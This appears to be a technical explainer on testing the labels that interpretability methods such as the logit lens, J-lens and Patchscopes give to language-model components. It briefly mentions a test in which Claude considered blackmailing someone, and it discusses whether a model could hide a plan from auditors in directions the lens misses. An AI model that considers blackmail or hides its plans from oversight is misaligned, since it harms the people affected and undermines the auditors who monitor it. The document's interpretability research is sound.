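To test whether the score reflects a head's importance, Madasu and colleagues disabled all the heads that scored 5 and, separately, all those that scored 0 or 1. The table shows how many heads they disabled each time and the resulting accuracy on CIFAR-10 (images of everyday objects and animals) and Food-101 (images of food). The names in brackets are the sources of the training data.

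| Model | Heads disabled (high / low) | CIFAR-10: unchanged / high / low | Food-101: unchanged / high / low |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 8 / 4 | 75.7 / 71.3 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 73.4 / 82.1 |
| ViT-B-32 (DataComp) | 11 / 8 | 72.1 / 70.5 / 70.4 | 41.7 / 38.1 / 40.8 |
| ViT-B-16 (OpenAI) | 10 / 4 | 78.1 / 63.9 / 76.4 | 88.7 / 76.4 / 87.4 |
| ViT-B-16 (LAION) | 13 / 6 | 82.8 / 78.9 / 75.4 | 86.6 / 67.5 / 81.4 |
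| ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) | 16 / 11 | 86.9 / 86.3 / 86.0 | 93.1 / 90.8 / 92.8 |
| ViT-L-14 (LAION) | 21 / 3 | 88.3 / 86.5 / 88.2 | 91.0 / 86.5 / 90.4 |

On Food-101, disabling the high-scoring heads did more damage than disabling the low-scoring ones in every model. On CIFAR-10, disabling the low-scoring heads did at least as much damage in three of the six models, even though there were fewer of them. The other comparisons are hard to interpret because more high-scoring heads were disabled, and disabling 21 heads would usually do more harm than disabling three. The same paper includes a fairer comparison between the high-scoring heads and an equal number chosen at random from the rest. Disabling the high-scoring heads still did more damage, although the difference was smaller in the larger models.

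Results for specific labels are more useful for judging whether a label is right. Disabling the heads labelled as location heads in a ViT-B-16 model lowered accuracy at recognising countries from 22.8% to 14.1%, while disabling heads with unrelated labels had little effect. However, a head can have a clear role and still make the model worse at a particular task. Lin and colleagues raised a measure of image-search performance from 79.9 to 82.5 by suppressing every head that had helped when removed on its own.

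Madasu and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring heads contribute to social bias. They gave the models neutral descriptions of 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and measured how unevenly the best-matching faces were spread across race and gender. Disabling the high-scoring heads reduced the skew in most cases, but often only slightly. The largest change on FairFace, a dataset of faces, was in ViT-B-16 (OpenAI), where racial skew fell from 64.6 to 55.6. In ViT-L-14 (OpenAI), it rose slightly, from 59.3 to 59.8.

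The paper concludes that the heads most important to performance also contribute most to bias. The evidence for the claim about bias is thin, because the bias tests don't include a comparison with random heads. The model with the largest fall in racial skew was also among those that lost the most accuracy, and a model may produce less skewed results just because it is worse at telling images apart.

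## Checking that the label does not come from the method

Several of the checks so far reuse part of the method that produced the label. CLIP scores the images meant to confirm the sentence that labels a head, and language models judge descriptions that language models wrote. A label can pass such a check and still be wrong about the component, because its words may come from the projection or from the person or model that wrote the description. This circularity objection covers several separate faults, and a control for one usually doesn't address the others.

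### What a random direction returns

Any vector with the right number of dimensions, even a random one, will produce a list of ten top-scoring tokens. For a random direction in GPT-2, the scores of the 50,257 tokens roughly follow a bell curve. The highest score is typically a little over four standard deviations above the average, and the tenth-highest is about 3.5 above. Scores this high therefore don't show that the label describes anything in the model.

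A coherent list is better evidence, but it also needs a baseline. Related tokens have similar vectors, so if "freezer" appears on the list for a random direction, "refrigerator" is likely to appear too. How often this happens depends on the model, so one can measure it by putting the lists for a few hundred random directions through the same procedure as the real ones. If 25% of features and 5% of random directions pass a coherence test, up to a fifth of the features that passed could have done so by luck.

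Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so a vector with independent random numbers in every coordinate looks nothing like them and is an easy baseline to beat. Random mixtures of real activations from the same layer make a fairer comparison.

The description-writing step needs the same test. In the pipeline of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had to name a theme for every list. The false-alarm rate of such a pipeline would be the share of random lists that get a confident, specific description.

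Random directions also favour tokens with long vectors, because the spread of a token's scores is proportional to its vector's length. Under the bell-curve assumption, a token whose vector is 50% longer than average is more than forty times as likely to make a random top-ten list. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* raises this as a possible explanation for one J-lens result, in which English words seemed to be the model's default even for text in other languages. English tokens may have slightly longer vectors, which would put them at the top of more lists.

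### Words that turn up on every list

Common words also have an advantage, and a small test of the J-lens on GPT-2 shows how large it can be. A self-described beginner reimplemented the lens and compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, by how highly each ranked the token the model went on to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer the two were nearly equal, with a rank of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

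This is weak evidence about large models, and the J-lens isn't meant for ranking the next token. But the J-lens also did worse on the next few tokens, which is closer to its purpose.

The logit lens and the J-lens both end in GPT-2's own final step, which adds a constant to each token's score that depends on the token but not on the text (the term w_t · b in the formula for direct logit attribution). Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, this constant had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of how often the token occurs, so frequency accounts for about 43% of its variance. At the first layer, subtracting the constant worsened the correct token's median rank from 43 to 910 with the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens. Much of the apparent success at that layer had therefore come from favouring common words. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens after the correction.

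The J-lens then seemed to do better at 7 of the 11 layers when the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in its matrix. But only nine different tokens ever came top across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the numbers kept belonged to two coordinates known to be unusually large in GPT-2 whatever the input. A lens that returns a comma for every text can do well when judged only by ranks, because commas are often a plausible next token.

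One correction deals with both frequent words and long vectors. It compares a token's score for one component with the same token's scores for many other components in the layer:

corrected score = (score for this component − token's mean score) / standard deviation of the token's scores

Correcting for each token's usual scores moves a comma that scores highly everywhere down the list. However, after the correction, a tiny difference can put a token whose scores hardly vary at the top. It is safest to print the corrected list beside the original and treat words that appear on both as the better evidence.

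### Networks that have learned nothing

A labelling method should give worse results on a network that has never been trained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they fed the trained models fresh noise in place of each token's embedding.

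A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from its activating texts. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in a text activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

The explanations of the random networks' features can be correct. A random network still receives real text, and a feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is correctly labelled with that word even if the network has learned nothing. A good score is therefore not evidence of learned computation. Heap and colleagues did find that the number of distinct tokens activating a feature tended to grow with depth in trained models, while features of the random networks kept responding to one or a few tokens.

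The experiment tested explanations written from activating texts, so it isn't direct evidence about vocabulary lists. One of its variants would be a good way to test them, because it randomises every layer but keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. If W_U were random too, the lists would be gibberish and the comparison would be too easy. With both trained matrices, the residual stream still contains each input token's trained embedding. In a model such as GPT-2, which uses the same token vectors for input and output, that alone could produce readable lists.

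For a claim about one behaviour, a matched model that lacks only that behaviour is a closer comparison than an untrained network.

### When the describing model knows the answer

The plain logit lens has no fitted parameters, so it can't add information beyond what W_U contains. The tuned lens can add more because it has a trained map for each layer, and so can the J++ lens, because its weights are fitted to a measure of list quality. A language model that turns activations into sentences can add the most, because it has already learned a great deal about the world.

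*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods of this last kind. Patchscopes copies an activation into another run of a model, where a prompt such as "The name of the city is" leads the model to describe the activation in words. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations.

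| What the describing model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| Activations, through LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Activations, through Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, even though Patchscopes got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer. The methods may still use the activations, but these questions can't be used to tell whether a description contains anything beyond the prompt. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. With activations from every position, this did about as well as LIT on most of the questions, so a describing model could succeed just by recovering the prompt.

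They then invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the target model on these facts. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, and LIT gave the correct country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target model on them, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. The describing models gave the stereotyped answers more often than the answers the target had learned.

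In the opposite arrangement, the researchers trained the describing model, but not the target, on a set of made-up facts, so a faithful description couldn't contain them. Patchscopes nevertheless gave the "correct" answer 37% of the time on average, and LIT 27%. When both models had been trained on such facts, the averages were 35% and 24%. The two experiments weren't perfectly matched, and some answers were correct by chance because each question had at most ten possible answers. But even those answers drew on what the describing model had learned, because the target had never been trained on them.

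The training of natural language autoencoders is meant to limit this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into the activation. A description scores better when the second model can rebuild the original activation from it.

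Training discourages empty phrases. In an experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the describing model initially added the same sentence about Carthage to every explanation. The sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of training, probably because it took up limited space without helping to tell one activation from another. A false statement that varies with the input is harder to remove. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

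They also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of whether explanations contain known information. This matters less for their purpose, which was to compare stages of training. Rewording the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models don't seem to pass much information through a hidden code.

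Both models in the autoencoder begin as copies of the model under study. If that model has a secret, the describing model's weights may contain it from the start. A true secret is valuable to an auditor wherever it came from, but its appearance in a description would be weak evidence that the activation being described represented it.

The matching control for a vocabulary label is easy to run. The label writer sees the prompt without the readout and writes a label. If it is the same label as the one written with the readout, the readout added nothing. Labels read from weights have no prompt, so the random lists have to be the control instead.

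### Scoring a label in a different space

Even without a describing model, the position of each word on a list depends on what the network learned in training. Suppose a model's training text mostly calls nurses "she", so the vectors for "nurse" and "she" lie close together. A component that writes a direction for female pronouns may then have "nurse" and "midwife" on its list, and a researcher could label it "healthcare". The list correctly shows which tokens gain, but the model's own bias has shaped the label. Another check in the same vector space would produce "nurse" again. Testing the component on texts about male nurses and female engineers would distinguish between the two interpretations, much as the shuffled facts did for the invented people.

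Measurements on CLIP show one score failing for this reason. Liu and colleagues searched for the heads that make CLIP read writing in images, and used a measure called the Clarity Score. This is the average similarity, in CLIP's space, between the images that most activate one unit of a head. Units that respond to an object should score high, and units that respond to writing should score low because their images have little in common besides the writing.

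To test the score, they printed different kinds of text on the same 2,500 images. For each kind of text, they ranked the heads by Clarity Score and compared the ranking with how much accuracy CLIP regained when they suppressed each head on its own. They then measured the similarity of the same sets of top images in DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The table shows the rank correlations, where 0 means that the score does not help find the heads whose suppression restores the most accuracy.

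| Printed on the images | CLIP space, ViT-B-16 | CLIP space, ViT-H-14 | DINOv2 space, ViT-B-16 | DINOv2 space, ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.611 | 0.280 | 0.522 | 0.206 |
| One repeated word | 0.479 | 0.135 | 0.590 | 0.230 |
| Words from a set of 5 | 0.166 | 0.000 | 0.592 | 0.284 |
| Words from a set of 100 | 0.329 | 0.190 | 0.480 | 0.306 |
| Scrambled letter shapes | 0.528 | 0.401 | 0.700 | 0.313 |
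| A shape without text | 0.610 | 0.251 | 0.555 | 0.177 |

With five words, the score in CLIP space fell sharply. Units that respond to writing tended to respond to images containing the same word. CLIP places those images close together because its embeddings also encode the word, so the units looked as though they responded to one kind of object. DINOv2 does not group images by the words in them, and its scores did not fall sharply in any condition.

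The paper attributes the collapse to a lack of variety in the text, but the score also lost almost half its value in ViT-B-16 with 100 words. DINOv2 did slightly worse than CLIP on clean images, so a second encoder isn't automatically better. DINOv2 is useful here because it doesn't share this fault, whereas a second CLIP model would probably have produced the same false clusters. The experiment tested a clustering score rather than text labels, but any label that someone checks by retrieving images in CLIP space is open to the same error.

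Liu and colleagues also ran a placebo test on their other measure, which tracks how much a unit depends on the patches where they inserted text. In ViT-B-16, scrambled letters ranked the heads almost the same way as real words did (a correlation of 0.978), so the heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. Even a plain border in place of the text gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects fairly well (about 0.55), so some heads labelled as text-reading in that model may partly be attending to borders. In the larger ViT-H-14, shapes without text gave much less predictive rankings, which supports the original label for that model.

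### When two readouts agree

Researchers often support one readout with another. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to estimate when a model has settled on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. At each step, they looked at the probability the lens gave to the correct answer. They ran several checks on the lens, and two of them show that agreement between readouts can be weak evidence.

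In one check, the lens at the final layer matched the model's actual output more than 99% of the time. The two have to match because the lens performs the same calculation as the model at that layer, so a lens that returned noise at every earlier layer would also pass. The problem also affects averages over layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13% of layers for most of the configurations tested, and the lens's readout is bound to converge with the model's output in those layers. Reports should therefore give a lens's results for each layer, and a label is more informative if it contains something that isn't among the model's top predictions.

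In another check, Li, Yang and colleagues compared the lens with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on whether the correct answer was present in 75.6% of steps. In practically all of the other 24.4%, only Patchscopes detected it. The paper concludes that the lens is conservative and rarely reports an answer that isn't there.

The same figures would appear if the lens had detected nothing. The table shows two possible ways to divide the steps, both consistent with the reported agreement.

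| Result at middle layers | A useful lens | A lens that never detects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both detect the answer | 50% | 0% |
| Neither detects it | 25.6% | 75.6% |
| Only Patchscopes detects it | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Only the lens detects it | 0% | 0% |
| Agreement | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.51 | 0 |

The truth probably lies between these. The late rise in Llama suggests that the lens often found nothing at middle layers, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show how often. It does support the narrower claim that the lens seldom detected the correct answer where Patchscopes missed it. Agreement of at least 99.2% with a tuned lens has the same weakness, since two methods that nearly always return "no" will nearly always agree.

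Patchscopes isn't an independent check either. Li and colleagues describe it as a general method that includes the logit lens and the tuned lens as special cases. When the describing model is a copy of the target, Patchscopes and these lenses all end in the same W_U, so a fault in how that matrix represents a word can affect all of them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* similarly says that the J-lens and natural language autoencoders are likely to be correlated, because both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. It still counts their agreement as some corroboration, which seems reasonable because the two methods are fitted differently and can make different mistakes.

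Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence for a label when the second method doesn't use W_U. The review's best example is multi-step arithmetic, where the J-lens found each intermediate result in its own band of layers. The original study also estimated directions for these concepts without the lens, using average differences between activations. Those directions worked in the same bands, which is hard to explain as a quirk of the vocabulary projection.

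### What it means that W_U is part of the model

The circularity objection has a good reply. W_U is part of the model and lies on the causal path from a component to the output, so a head's score for "Paris" is the amount by which the head directly raises that logit. The label "promotes Paris" states the result of that calculation. The worry about shared associations doesn't apply, because the model uses those same associations to choose its words.

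This argument supports labels that describe a direct effect on the output. With the J-lens, it also applies to effects that pass through later layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that the lens is closer to a causal method than most ways of finding concept directions. But its derivatives are averages and hold only for small changes, so the support is weaker for these effects than for direct ones.

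The reply does not support claims about inputs, because W_U does not affect when a component becomes active. It only partly supports claims about content, which still need to be tested by intervention. It also doesn't apply to the sentence GPT-4o mini writes about a list, because that sentence is not in the network.

Adding a random vector to the last layer makes the tokens at the top of the vector's list more likely, so the list is correct even though the model may never use that direction. The causal argument therefore establishes what a vector would do, but a comparison with random directions is still needed to show that the vector is worth naming.

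For CLIP, whether a label describes part of the model's calculation depends on how people use the model. When CLIP matches an image to captions, the captions' vectors are part of the calculation, and a head that writes towards "a photo of a beach" raises the image's match with that caption. If another system uses only CLIP's image network, the captions are not part of the calculation. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained maps from other image models into CLIP's space, but those models don't use the maps in their own calculations, so the resulting labels are purely analogies.

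### Controls to run

Random directions and token baselines need little more than matrix multiplications, so every labelling run should include them. Randomising the layers takes the most compute of any control because it requires fitting new autoencoders or lenses, and it matters mainly for claims about what a network has learned.

| Control | How to run it | Reason to doubt the label |
|---|---|---|
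| Random directions | Label random mixtures of activations from the same layer, mixed in with the real components | The random lists look as coherent as the real ones |
| Token baseline | Standardise each token's score across the layer's components | The key words drop off the list |
| Separate layers | Report each layer on its own, and compare the label with the model's top predictions | The label appears only in the last layers and repeats the output |
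| Untrained layers | Keep the token vectors, randomise everything between them and repeat the labelling | The random network's labels score as well |
| Prompt only | Ask for a label from the text without the readout | The label comes out the same |
| Broken associations | Use inputs in which the usual pairing doesn't hold | The component follows the other half of the pair |
| Second encoder | Score the activating examples in a model with different training | The score holds only in the original space |
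| Placebo input | Replace the supposed trigger with something of the same size and position | The component responds just as strongly |
| Different method | Compare with a method that doesn't use W_U, and count shared positives and shared negatives separately | The agreement is no better than chance |

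## Recognising wrong and missing labels

A label can pass all of these controls and still be wrong, because projecting a component through W_U may show what it does badly or not at all. Some of these failures are easy to spot in the readout, but others produce an ordinary list of words.

### Models and layers that give nonsense

On a few older models, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the logit lens fails at most depths. For GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues describe an early workaround that runs the intermediate vector through the model's last layer before applying W_U. This helped only partly, and the tuned lens worked much better.

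These models came out in 2021 and 2022, so their failures are now mainly of historical interest. In more recent models, the usual problem is poor labels in the lower layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question that the model answers with "red" after working out that the planet is Mars. The J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the lower 58% of the network.

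Any lens could fail completely on a new model, so it is worth testing it first on a few dozen ordinary sentences. If a layer's top token is usually the input token, or one of the same few tokens regardless of the text, that layer's token lists shouldn't be used for labels.

The tuned lens can hide this problem because its lists for early layers look sensible. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A is close to the identity, and that removing the added vector b made the readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage in those layers therefore comes from b, which is the same for every text. Comparing the lists for several unrelated texts would reveal b's influence.

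It is less clear whether early layers contain anything to label. The R-lens results suggest that some of the noise comes from the lens. But Gurnee and colleagues also measured the change with depth without a lens, by blending the embeddings of two countries and putting the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the model's state varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, it jumped to one country or the other. J-lens lists become readable at about the same depth, so part of what the lens fails to find in early layers may not have formed yet.

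### Directions that W_U barely reads

A component can change the output a lot without favouring any word. Suppose the only two tokens are "Paris" and "Rome", that their vectors in W_U are (5, 0) and (3, 0), and that normalisation divides a vector by its length. A stream of (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), which scores 5 for "Paris" and 3 for "Rome", giving "Paris" a probability of 88%. A neuron then adds (0, 4), which scores zero for both tokens because W_U ignores the second number. The stream becomes (3, 4), and its length rises from 3 to 5. After normalisation, the scores are therefore only 3 and 1.8, and the probability of "Paris" drops to 77%.

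This neuron's only effect is to make the model less confident. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it holds the divisor fixed.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons like this in the last layer of GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how spread out a prediction is. To find them, Stolfo and colleagues looked for long output vectors with nearly flat scores. For a neuron with output vector v, they measured flatness as

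variance over all tokens t of (w_t · v) / (|w_t| × |v|)

A long vector with a very low variance probably does something useful, because training penalises large weights and would otherwise tend to shrink it.

Singular value decomposition of W_U in GPT-2 small gives 768 directions, and W_U maps about the last dozen to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

Stolfo and colleagues then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens, once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it fixed. The two results hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the effect with the divisor fixed was only a small fraction of the total effect.

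An entropy neuron still has a list of ten top-scoring tokens, even though its scores are all tiny. But the correct label would be something like "lowers confidence", which no list of tokens can express. In repetitive text, for example, these neurons reduce the probability the model assigns to the repetition continuing.

The same paper also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Even if the list for such a neuron is accurate, someone reading the top of it might wrongly label the neuron "punctuation and function words". The neuron's role is to move the whole prediction towards or away from general word frequencies.

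The largest model in that study has 7 billion parameters. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, looked for a similar blind spot in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion. Cancedda called the 5% of directions that W_U reads least "dark", or 256 of the 5,120 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, and initially guessed that models might use them to carry information over long distances without disturbing the next prediction.

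The main use turned out to be supporting attention sinks. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing to fetch has to put its attention somewhere harmless, usually on the first token. Researchers call this token an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feed-forward block writes a very large, almost entirely dark vector at the first token, which stays there until the last few layers erase it.

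The model depends heavily on the dark directions. When Cancedda filtered out about a tenth of the directions after that block, including the dark ones, the model continued a prompt about watching bears in Alaska with strings like "the S, the E, the S". When Cancedda removed a similar share but kept the dark directions, the model wrote fluently about grizzly bears.

Cancedda also proposes a number that can go next to any readout:

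dark ratio = length of the vector's dark part / length of the rest

A high ratio means the list describes only a small part of the vector. The average ratio across all tokens stayed below 0.75. In the upper two thirds of the network, the ratio was well above average for tokens that later tokens steadily attended to. Those tokens may be additional sinks, but the evidence is inconclusive.

An auditor might worry that a model could hide a plan in directions that the logit lens doesn't reveal. One of Cancedda's experiments is partly reassuring. Swapping the dark parts of two unrelated texts, at every token except the first, did not cause the sharp loss of accuracy that removing the first token's dark part caused. So most of the dark content in Llama 2 seems interchangeable. But this result is an average over ordinary text, and a signal that the model used once in ten thousand prompts would hardly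 affect it.

Some components also have no useful list of tokens, even though their positions in the residual stream are readable. Examples include features that steer attention and vectors that determine which task the model performs.

The reverse problem arises when people compare vectors instead of reading them, because two late states can have a high cosine similarity and still need different labels. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) followed words such as "bank" through GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. The states for the two meanings differed most in the middle layers and became more alike in the later layers, where the predictions differed most. Transplanting a late state from one sentence to the other showed that it still determined the output. A plausible reason is that the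 two states share a large part that has little effect on the logits through W_U and differ in a small part that has a strong effect.

### Words that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes to the residual stream is still there after the last layer. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that this may not hold, because the stream has limited room and some components may erase what earlier ones wrote.

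Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small model with four layers. They measured how much of a head's output was still in the stream at each later point:

projection ratio = (stream · head output) / |head output|²

The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 in the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues kept that output out of what the six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to the first head's output when they cancelled it.

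This produces two wrong labels. The first head appears to promote certain words and the erasing heads appear to oppose them, but most of the effect never reaches the output. On 30 samples of ordinary text, the two sets of contributions were correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts that would tempt a researcher into the mistake. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Under direct logit attribution, the first-layer head appears to favour "bottom" over "top", which looks reasonable. But the head scored about the same when it received unrelated text instead, across 300 samples. The scores of other heads that seemed to matter for these prompts changed a great deal under the same test.

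The signs of a misleading label are a score that does not depend on the text and later components with opposite scores. Janiak and colleagues recommend using many prompts with different correct answers and checking the result by activation patching, which replaces a component's activations with those from another text. Subtracting the head's average output before projecting it would probably also have exposed this case, since the misleading part barely varied.

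The J-lens should be less vulnerable to erasure, because its derivatives pass through the erasing heads and would shrink along a direction that those heads cancel. The study predates the J-lens and didn't test this. It also covers one head in one very small model, so it shows that erasure can happen but not how common it is in large models.

Some heads lower a word's score to remove what an earlier component wrote, but others, such as the "negative name mover" heads, do so as part of the task. Hiding the earlier component's output from the head helps to tell the two apart, because a head that only removes that output should then stop lowering the word's score.

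### Concepts without a token

All the lenses built on W_U can return only single tokens. In a test where Claude considered blackmailing someone, the J-lens returned "black" and "ext", the second presumably from "extortion". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, the closest token it returned was "phot". "Phot" looks incomplete, but "black" is more misleading because it is also a complete word, and could lead a reader to label the state as being about colour or race.

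Models that split numbers into digits also have no single token for numbers such as twenty-two. Other models do. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-lens lists showed 21, then 42, then 49. So when an expected word is missing, the first thing to check is whether the tokenizer has a single token for it.

Even when a concept has a token, the model may not represent the concept in that token's direction. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept's J-lens direction for another's in prompts that asked for a related fact. The answer changed accordingly in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but never with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words. In either case, the J-lens direction for "seven" doesn't reliably represent the number seven.

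The same paper offers two extensions. The template lens gives a direction to each of about 12,700 common words, whatever their length. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers average the model's state at the end of those passages. The word's direction is then

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (average state before this word − average state before any word)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the states, which measures how their coordinates vary together, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions in which the states vary a lot.

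On 126 questions with an unstated intermediate concept, the J-lens found single-token concepts well but did much worse on longer ones. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping its directions for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. However, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words appear on many of its lists. It also needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and someone has to choose the words.

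The oracle lens removes that last restriction by training a model to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous amount of a painkiller, one of its phrases was "dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" Such phrases are much easier to interpret than a list of tokens, but producing them requires training two extra models. In the version Gurnee and colleagues tested, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling to even out the directions.

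A different vocabulary can also reveal a concept. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* lists four Chinese tokens, including 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence"), that appeared on ambiguous sentences in Qwen. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, they appeared just before "song" or "poem". They also appeared on crossword clues and gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. The researchers suspect that models with mostly English vocabularies have the same state but no single token for it.

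The group also subtracted these directions while Qwen processed "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally explained the pun, but with the directions subtracted, it praised the nutritional value of eggs in the example the group chose to print. Across 50 runs per prompt, subtracting the directions reduced how often the model recognised puns, rhymes and wordplay. But removing the directions completely had little effect, and the group had picked prompts where the tokens were prominent. "Working out what kind of text this is" is therefore a promising but unproven label for this state.

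A word can also be missing from the labels even when the vocabulary contains it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage whose lines were about 46 characters long. The model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have used the line length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65".

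A quick test for a missing label is to ask the model about the suspected information and then read the labels on the same text again. If the word now appears, the model can work out the information from that text. If it still doesn't appear, the test is inconclusive.

### English words in multilingual models

Readouts from multilingual models often contain English words when neither the input nor the output is English. Wendler and colleagues reported this pattern in Llama 2 models in 2024, and some researchers have since described such models as translating everything into English and back. The same readouts have at least three other explanations:

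- The model may use a concept that belongs to no language, but whose direction happens to lie closest to the English word.
- English tokens may score higher in general, because they are more frequent or have longer vectors.
- The other language may have no single token for the word, so only the English one can appear whole.

The first two can combine. Suppose the first number in a vector represents large size and the second represents language, positive for English and negative for Chinese. The model's state is (1, 0). If the vector for "big" is (1.1, 1) and the vector for its Chinese translation 大 is (1, −1), "big" scores 1.1 and 大 scores 1, so the readout is English even though the state represents large size in no particular language.

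Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, compared three models trained on different mixes of languages. Llama 3.1 8B learned mostly from English, Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B had extensive further training on Chinese, and Aya-23 8B learned from a more balanced mix of 23 languages. The researchers gave the models word-translation tasks, applied the logit lens at every layer, and added up the probabilities of the correct word and its synonyms in each of 13 languages.

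When translating from English to Chinese, Llama's readouts were mostly English until the last layers, while Chinese-LLaMA's were mostly Chinese throughout. Aya's readouts contained several languages in the later layers, including Japanese, but English was the strongest. Across 54 tasks, Aya's readouts differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages.

So English readouts aren't a universal property of language models, but the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. More training on Chinese could change the language in which a model works, but it would also change the position of its concepts and the frequency of its tokens. Chinese-LLaMA's tokenizer also gained 20,000 tokens. In a translation *from* English, an English word in the readout may be an echo of the input. Echoes can't fully explain the readouts, because the output language affected them more than the input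 language did (for 12 languages against 7).

Trinley and colleagues take the Japanese words as a sign that Aya draws on related languages. Chinese and Japanese aren't related, but they share many characters, and this seems a more likely explanation. The dataset was designed to minimise shared tokens between languages, but the shared characters could still have brought the tokens' vectors closer together during training.

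Interventions give stronger evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its lists contained "big" and "bigger" in English. Replacing the directions for those words with the ones for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The later layers were using something along the English directions, so token frequency alone can't explain the result.

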